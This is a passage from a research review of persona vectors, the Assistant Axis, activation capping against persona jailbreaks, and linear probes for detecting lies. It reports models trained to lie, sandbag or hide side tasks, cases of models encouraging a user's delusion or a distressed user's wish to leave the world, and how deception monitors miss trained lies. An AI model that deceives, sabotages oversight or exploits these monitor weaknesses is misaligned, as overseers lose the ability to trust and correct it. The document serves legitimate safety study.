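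The method of fine-tuning matters too. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4% of the chat version's answers were misaligned, but with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, only 0.3% were. In one set of measurements, LoRA moved the activations towards a misalignment direction (the cosine between the shift and the direction was 0.11) and full fine-tuning moved them away (−0.10). On a different set of answers, both methods moved the chat model's activations away from the direction, although full fine-tuning still moved them further. A shift away from the direction is therefore not enough to show that training was safe, and it helps to compare the model with one trained in the same way on harmless data.

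Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent misalignment by steering away from the direction while training on bad medical advice. This instead raised the share of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from 24% to 50% in a 7B model. A possible explanation is that training compensates for the steering, and the compensation remains when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Persona Vectors*, steering towards an unwanted trait during training. They say this reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait.

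### Can a shift warn of misbehaviour before it appears?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature rose substantially, but the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

But each mixture produced a separate model, so these results don't track one model through training. The feature is evidently more sensitive to bad data than the behavioural test, but the model trained on 5% bad data might never have misbehaved, in which case the warning would be a false alarm. A more convincing case is a model that the team trained to cheat on coding problems. It also scored 0% on the main test while its toxic persona feature became more active, and other tests showed that it had become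 more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Nghiem and colleagues directly compared the timing of their monitor, which uses seven trait directions, with that of a behavioural test. They checked each model every 10 training steps. In the 24 test runs that eventually became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. On average, it was 0.4 training steps ahead. All five of its false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been early warnings. Even so, the monitor is more useful as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test than as a forecast.

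A monitor that uses persona directions also has to distinguish harmful change from ordinary change. When the researchers trained models on either safe or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports, safe training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. The pattern across the seven traits still separated the two kinds of training well, falsely flagging 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missing 6.2% of dangerous ones.

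The monitor was less reliable when the training setup changed. After calibration on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints from full fine-tuning. It missed all dangerous checkpoints from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it had not been calibrated on, and 16% after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the new training began, because it measures change from the starting point.

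Behaviour within the training domain may be a simpler warning sign that a persona will spread to other domains. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a persona in its training domain often predicts the rate in other domains. This relationship depends on which layers change during training. For an unsafe persona, training only the earlier layers made the behaviour spread more.

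### Screening the training data

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues proposed identifying harmful data before training by running a dataset through the model and projecting the activations onto persona vectors. A dataset with an unusually high projection for evil, for example, would be suspect.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this idea on false but otherwise harmless data. They first trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. For maths, the share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. Projections onto the dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism directions rose in the trained models. They were also higher for data that was more wrong, even before any training, so screening seems to work so far.

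They then made a harder comparison using 12 facts from recent events. For each fact, they generated two datasets asserting the same falsehood. For the first, they told the model to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. Training on the first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

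The persona vectors did not reveal this difference. Both false datasets had higher projections for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching true datasets, but the increases were similar. The vectors detected that the data was false, but not how much harm it would do. Filters that read the text did worse. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and GPT-4o at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

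Screening can also flag data that does little harm. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. Many were about villains, domination or abuse. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. Training on such text often made models incoherent but did not reliably make them misaligned, even when the researchers turned it into questions and answers. After training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time. A filter based on these features might therefore discard a lot of fiction while giving little indication of which data is dangerous.

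In the experiment with false facts, a better predictor of misalignment was whether the model still represented the truth after training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a linear probe to measure how much truer the original fact scored than the false one. Among models trained on the first kind of dataset, this gap correlated at 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions, although a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern. Models that repeated a falsehood while still representing the truth behaved worst. The measurement requires a trained model, so it can help check an update before release but cannot screen the data before training.

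## Can a model's departure from its Assistant character be measured?

Each persona vector so far measures one trait that researchers chose in advance, but a model can also stop behaving like the Assistant in ways those traits don't cover. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues use a single direction to measure how far a model has moved from its default character towards any other. In three open models, this measurement tracked changes of character during conversations. In two of them, keeping the measurement above a threshold prevented more than half of the harmful responses to one kind of attack. However, the axis does not identify which character replaced the Assistant, and a threshold set in English does not carry over to other languages.

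### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model labeled each response as fully playing the role, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it.

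In this study, a role vector is the average middle-layer activation over all response tokens for one role. The researchers treated full and partial role-play separately, so "robot" could have two vectors, and they required at least ten responses for each vector. This left between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

They then used PCA, as Zou and colleagues did for honesty, to find the main ways in which the characters differ. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most around their average. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Suppose the role vectors are (4, 1) for a consultant, (4, −1) for a reviewer, (−4, 1) for an angel and (−4, −1) for a demon. Their average is (0, 0), and the variance is 16 along the first entry and 1 along the second. The first component is therefore (1, 0), and it explains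 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. This component separates the consultant and reviewer from the angel and demon, but it doesn't distinguish the angel from the demon.

In the real data, 4 components explained 70% of the variance among roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for activations with thousands of entries, and Lu and colleagues call the result a low-dimensional persona space. They did not test reasoning models, but *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found something similar in a set of models that included three reasoning models. Its eight persona vectors spanned the equivalent of about two to four independent directions.

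Persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 responses from ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Further training can also change the space. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on insecure code represented role prompts with fewer effective directions, especially near the output. A persona space computed before fine-tuning may therefore fit the model less well afterwards.

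### From the map to an axis

The first component had much the same meaning in all three models, with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The other components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective characters such as swarm and hive to individual ones such as teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

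To locate the Assistant among these roles, the researchers had each model answer the same questions without a role. They then measured the Assistant's position on each component, using a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. The Assistant was 0.03 from one end on the first component, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. The main difference between characters therefore seemed to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

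Lu and colleagues did not use the first component as their measure, though. They defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activation as the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors for full role-play)

The vector v is a difference of means, like a single-trait persona vector, but it contrasts the Assistant with the average of many characters. Responses with higher projections onto v are more Assistant-like.

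The axis and the first component had a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and steering with either had similar effects. The researchers prefer the axis because PCA uses only the roles, not the Assistant, so its first component is whatever distinguishes the roles most, and that could be something else in another model. This happened in Llama 3.1 70B, where the Assistant was not at either end of the first component. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Assistant Axis* no longer describes the axis as the leading component of persona space.

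Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers added it to base models completing phrases such as "My job is to", the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The role vectors of Gemma's base and chat versions were also nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions were processing the same text, written by the chat version.

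Steering also changed how the chat models described themselves, as steering the Assistant-related feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the prompt.

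### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues looked for changes of character that occur without steering by simulating conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, personal problems that people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user, and each held 100 conversations per subject with each tested model. The tested models had no system prompt.

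The models stayed close to the Assistant throughout conversations about coding. They mostly did so in conversations about writing too, although Gemma drifted when users asked for particular creative voices. In conversations about therapy and philosophy, all three models moved well away from the Assistant, whichever model played the user. The researchers call this persona drift. It happened even though nobody had tried to make the models change character. However, the users were simulated, and real users may behave differently.

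The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The researchers converted each user message into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and used it to predict the position of the next response. The embedding explained between 53% and 77% of the variance (R²) in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response.

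The second figure need not contradict the first, because it is roughly what one would expect if the model's position simply followed the latest message. The change in position from one response to the next also depends on where the previous response was, which the latest message does not determine. Suppose the latest message determines 65% of the variance in position, the rest is random, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The latest message then predicts about 10% of the variance in the change. On this reading, a model moves away from the Assistant character because the user's messages gradually become more emotional or philosophical.

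Requests for specific tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models in their Assistant character. The models moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings or describe their experiences, revealed emotional vulnerability, or asked for a distinctive literary voice.

A model's own earlier responses can also affect which character it presents. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen had begun presenting itself as conscious. When a model processes a token, it stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses to bring information to later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin shifted these vectors towards the Assistant, but only for Qwen's earlier responses, and left the text unchanged. They then asked Qwen ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every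 time with it. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers a single conversation, but it suggests that a character persists partly because the model attends to its own past activations.

Beckmann and Butlin also measured Qwen's position on the axis while it was reading the user's messages. These readings hardly changed when they held Qwen's responses near the Assistant end. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user during the user's turn. If so, a monitor that averaged over the whole conversation would combine readings about both speakers, so it is safer to score only the model's responses.

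In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features behind such shifts. In Gemma 3 4B, they found features that distinguish ordinary Assistant responses from the model's state during role-play and storytelling, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. When users expressed strong emotions, the Assistant sometimes entered this state without being asked to play a role, and its responses became strange and theatrical. Gemma entered it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues consider this mode a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis.

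### Angels and demons

To test whether drift makes harmful behaviour more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, which spread the models widely along the axis. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer next. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance from the Assistant accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers.

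The axis is more informative at the Assistant end. Openings near that end very rarely led to harmful answers. At the other end, some personas often complied with harmful requests and others did not, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. In the numerical example, both have a projection of −4 on the direction (1, 0) and differ only in the second entry, which does not affect the projection.

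A low score therefore suggests that the model has left its usual character and deserves closer attention, perhaps using a second direction that measures malice. A high score is more reassuring, but this experiment tested only harm that followed a change of role, so it does not show whether the axis would detect a model that lies or gives dangerous advice in its ordinary Assistant voice.

### Activation capping

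A correlation between distance and harm could arise because prompts for villainous roles cause both. To test whether the position itself matters, Lu and colleagues changed it while keeping the prompts the same. Their method, activation capping, replaces each activation h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If the projection h·v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, the consultant at (4, 1) stays where it is, while the demon at (−4, −1) moves to (3, −1). The demon's second entry remains −1, so capping makes it more like the Assistant without removing what distinguishes it from the angel.

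The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character willing to do harm. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful responses 65.3 to 88.5% of the time across the three models studied, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping a single layer was not enough, so the researchers tried groups of adjacent layers at several thresholds. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

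With these settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%), while performance held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that the models use the axis, because the prompts were identical and the models still seemed to work normally. The estimated effect may be somewhat too high, since the researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of test. Many attacks still succeeded, as a 60% reduction from the original rates would leave about 26 to 35% of all attacks producing harmful responses.

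The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections in a collection of 912,000 responses, most of them to prompts for various roles and traits. The average Assistant response has about the same projection. Capping may therefore slightly change many ordinary responses as well as those that have clearly drifted, which makes it more important that test scores were preserved.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with the same user messages and capping on. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen's projection fell as the user pressed it, and the model eventually wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another conversation, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world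 behind, while the capped version identified the signs of a crisis and suggested contact with other people. These cases illustrate the method well but are too few to show how often it would help.

### The same Assistant in other languages?

Lu and colleagues worked in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in the same language had a cosine similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so random variation explains only a small part of the differences between languages. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of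 only 0.621 despite its large share of web text.

The English threshold didn't work for other languages. With no role assigned, Qwen's average activation was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and the gap was generally larger in languages with less web text. A monitor using this threshold would report that the model had left its Assistant character whenever someone wrote in Swahili, and capping would alter its ordinary responses. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is in fact closer to role-playing in these languages, which would fit with jailbreaks succeeding more often in them. But the choice of language might also move activations along the English axis for reasons unrelated to character, as the cat raised the cheerfulness score in the earlier example.

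Steering worked in other languages, and the choice of axis made only a small difference. Across nine languages, steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away from the Assistant increased that rate by 2.1 percentage points more with a language's own axis than with the English axis. So the English axis may be adequate for steering in another language even where its threshold is useless for detection. No human checked the machine-translated prompts, which could affect the results most in the languages with the least text.

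### One character, many or none?

When a model drifts from the Assistant to a persona that claims to be conscious, one could describe this as one character changing, a second character replacing the first, or a change in a text with no character behind it. Which description is right matters to philosophers who ask whether AI systems could have interests, because interests must belong to something. Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona space is relevant to the answer. They do not assume that models are conscious, and they note that the question arises even for someone who treats a model's beliefs and desires as a useful fiction.

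On an older view, a language model is a simulator that produces a vast range of short-lived characters and is not itself any of them. Anthropic has since proposed the persona selection model, in which users of an AI assistant mainly interact with one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain the system's behaviour. This proposal leaves open how the model relates to this character. The model may have its own agency and play the Assistant for its own reasons, or it may be more like a neutral simulation engine, with the Assistant as a person inside the simulation.

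Beckmann and Butlin defend three ways of counting minds. Suppose two people have separate conversations with the same model, and each drifts from the Assistant to a persona that claims to be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this persona "Aura".

| View | What counts as one mind | Minds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | 2, one per conversation |
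| Instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which one persona is active | 4, an Assistant and an Aura in each |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, in any conversation | 2, one Assistant and one Aura |

On the virtual instance view, drift is a change of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people would say that he was still the same person. Similarly, Aura can still draw on everything that the model stored while it was the Assistant. This is awkward for the instance-persona view, on which Aura is a new mind that starts out connected to someone else's memories. But each mind on the instance-persona view has a coherent set of values, which makes its behaviour easier to predict and gives it more plausible interests.

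The model-persona view fits the reaction of a user who loses an account, gets the same model to produce the Aura persona again and feels reunited with a friend. But the two Auras share no memories, and what one user tells the first may contradict what another user tells the second. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind with many separate branches would be strange but not impossible.

The model-persona view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, so that we can tell when the same persona has returned. Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona space contains regions that a model tends to move into and stay in. Their best evidence is for the Assistant and for an "evil" persona on which different kinds of harmful fine-tuning converge. The evidence for Aura is more tentative. The small number of principal components does not establish that such regions exist, because characters could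 be spread evenly over a few dimensions.

The drift experiments give mixed evidence on whether the Assistant is a region that attracts the model. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen played a broker of information for insider trading but returned to the Assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns. We would expect this if the Assistant attracted the model. But the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, so it seems to follow the user more than it resists being moved.

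Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all three ways of counting. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) calls his position illusionism about characters, the view that the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his argument, each token comes from a separate pass through the model, and only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next, which is too little to sustain a persisting individual.

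Beckmann and Butlin respond that attention provides much richer connections. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. For example, when Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word, "rabbit", was active before the line began.

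An illusionist could answer that the transcript and the weights normally determine all of this information. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually recomputes it from the text. In the experiment with the edited responses, however, changing the stored vectors changed who Qwen claimed to be while the transcript stayed the same. This shows that later passes use what earlier ones stored, but it doesn't show that the stored information amounts to the mental life of an individual.

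Even if a model contains characters, some of the roles it plays may not be separate ones. Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma acting as the Assistant, playing four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and writing stories. Features that induce Assistant-like behaviour remained partly active during role-play. In stories, they had no measurable share of activity at the middle and later layers tested. This suggests that a model told to be a janitor is still partly the Assistant, while a janitor in a story it writes is not. The evidence is thin, since only eight such features passed the researchers' filters at the early layer, five at the middle one and two at the later one. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be coherently defined in many ways, including as the instance, the model or the persona. If so, even a complete map of persona space might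 not determine how many characters a model contains.

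## How well do probes detect lying and deception?

Probes detect lies very well in some tests and barely at all in others. In early 2025, a simple linear probe caught nearly every deceptive response in a few staged scenarios. In June 2026, a probe of the same design did little better than chance on models trained to lie. By October, probes trained on far more examples detected sabotage by AI agents better than language models did by reading a record of the agents' actions.

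### The Apollo Research probe

Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, trained probes on two simple datasets (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*). One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, as Zou and colleagues had done. The other consisted of responses to role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

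Their probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this performance too weak for a robust defence against deception, and there are good reasons to agree. They tested one model in a handful of scenarios. They also measured false alarms on chat unrelated to deception, so we don't know how often the probe would flag an honest conversation about fraud or an accurate summary of a story about a liar. And a 1% false positive rate is high for a monitor that checks millions of responses when few of them are deceptive.

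The published share of deceptive responses caught may also be too high. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work and could match the published figures only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages on harmless chat. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

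Pooling tokens across responses can set the threshold too low when the highest-scoring harmless responses are short. Suppose 980 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, with every token scoring 1, and another 20 have five tokens each, with every token scoring 5. The short responses contribute only 100 of the 98,100 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens is 1. But if the probe flags every response with an average score above 1, it flags all 20 short ones, a false positive rate of 2%. To keep the rate at or below 1%, the threshold has to rise to 5, and the probe then misses a lie that scores 3.

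### When is a false statement a lie?

A test of lie detectors needs evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues explain why with the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to produce the words as a reflex, without representing them as false. The output is the same in all three cases, and if a test counts them all as lies, even a perfect detector will appear to fail.

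When a model already knows a fact, researchers can compare its answers with and without pressure. In a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers first asked a question neutrally to record the model's stated belief, then asked it again under pressure, such as a threat or a role-play framing. If the second answer contradicted the stated belief, another language model checked whether it was a lie.

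This procedure is less convincing for role-play, because a model playing a character could adopt the character's beliefs. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) told models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed between 41 and 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings on these statements also shifted towards "true". If those readings reflect belief, the models were not lying.

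However, removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%. The models' answers therefore depended mostly on something else, and the probe readings are weak evidence of what the models believed when they answered.

Beliefs that come from fine-tuning are even harder to establish. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms (models deliberately given a fault to test detectors). They found little evidence that most of these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The developers of one family, trained to sandbag, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". In another family, a model that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was male in 23% of cases where gender mattered.

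Any attempt to fix this problem is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained their own 13 model organisms, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. They built each kind from both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, except for one combination that did not lie consistently enough. One kind invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. Another underperforms on maths questions in English but not in other languages. Two others have a fixed belief about the user's gender, one that the user is female and the other that the user is male.

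To train each one, they wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and told the model to deny it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions, some to bring out the behaviour and others to mark its limits. The original Qwen model answered them under the system prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small edits for consistency. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the edited answers and the reasoning that preceded them. The resulting models discuss the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) but deny it in their answers. For example, one writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells her it has no information about her gender.

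As a further check, the researchers used prompts that depended on the hidden belief without mentioning it. One prompt was a request for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models built from Qwen 3.5 applied the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built from Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths models reasoned about sandbagging on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Some prompts can be answered without the belief, so even a model that held it firmly would not score 100%.

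They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe uses the design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with contrasting instructions and simple facts as training data.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation where it answers yes or no. Its training data consist of true and false answers about which country a city is in, with some of the lies followed by a confession and others by a denial.
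- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no".
- The chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A grade of 8 or more counts as a detection.

For comparison, the researchers also tested the detectors on prompted lies. They gave 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They used 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between model capability and detector accuracy ranged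 from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with capability.

The two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier did much worse on the models trained to lie than on the corresponding original models prompted to lie. The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

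| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Much of the problem was the threshold. The researchers had chosen it so that the probes would flag 1% of ordinary chat, and few of the trained lies scored above it. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the Apollo probe caught about 5% of the lies, and 0.65 would mean that the Did-You-Lie probe caught 31%. A better threshold would help, but a developer would struggle to choose one without examples of the model's lies.

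Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. The researchers gave ordinary Qwen models the system prompts for the gender behaviour, so the same lies came from an instruction instead of fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had a balanced accuracy near 0.5, so they seem not to generalise to this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the fine-tuned models.

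Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other methods, even if they detect something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that detectors can support claims such as "there is a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a particular goal." The researchers conclude that the weak hope remains plausible but the strong one is far from achievable.

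### Why the judge did so well

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, far above the other detectors. But the researchers had also used the chain of thought to decide which responses counted as lies. They discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the remaining lies were the ones a reader of the reasoning was most likely to catch.

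Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals what it believes for only 50 of them. The judge catches 45 of those 50 and none of the others, which is 45% of all the lies. But the filter removes the other 50 from the test, so the measured detection rate is 90%.

The models were also unusually open in their reasoning, because they were fine-tuned on reasoning that discussed the hidden behaviour. Nobody had told them to keep that behaviour out of their reasoning. The judge's score is therefore good evidence that a language model can recognise a lie when the reasoning reveals it, but it does not show how often a dishonest model's reasoning would reveal the lie.

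### A larger and more varied training set

Cooney and colleagues suggested improvements such as training detectors on more diverse lies and reading more than one layer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, pursued similar ideas in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and they believe it is the largest and most diverse of its kind.

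Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. They do not try to detect deceptive intent or true but misleading statements. In FIBS, the evidence for the model's belief is almost always in the transcript or common knowledge, and the researchers call such cases contextual. For example, if a tool reports that a file is missing and the model tells the user that the file is there, the transcript alone shows that the statement is a knowing falsehood. The labels for contextual cases don't depend on which model produced the text, so the same dataset can train probes for many models.

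About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The label records only whether this reply is true. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. A probe therefore has to detect whether the reply matches what came before, because neither the word used nor the presence of an earlier lie is enough to determine the label.

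Another 18% of the transcripts include deception games, instructions to lie, and long conversations in which the assistant writes the final response after behaving disreputably. The remaining 6% cover cases such as misreported tool results. The researchers balanced the labels exactly, controlled for transcript length and limited each source to 8,000 examples. They compared the labels with Claude Fable 5's judgements and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

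They compared four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest, and the only one that is a linear probe in the usual sense, fits a linear probe to each layer and averages the results. Another applies a small neural network to each layer. The EFC probe also uses how the activations vary together across tokens. The most complicated, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. For Qwen3.5-397B, the linear version has about 25,000 parameters and the axial probe about 7.3 million.

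FIBS is mostly artificial. Only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all the text used to train each probe. FAR.AI followed FIBS in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in many fields. It serves as training data for new probes and as a test of how the FIBS probes perform on models of different sizes.

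### Probes compared with monitors that read actions

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using tools. The tests used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena and 628 tasks from BashArena. In the honest runs, the agent had only an ordinary task, while in the others it also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the step at which each agent began the side task. The detectors had to distinguish that step and all later ones from the earlier steps and from every step of the honest runs.

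An agent running commands may not assert anything, so the researchers supplied an assertion for the probe to score. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the model once with the reply "No." and once with "Yes." The detector's score is the probe's falsehood score for "No." minus its score for "Yes." If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the difference of 0.7 suggests that a denial would be false. If a tense situation raises both to about 0.8, the difference is close to zero. The detector therefore measures whether the model represents itself as having done something unrequested, not whether it was about to deceive anyone.

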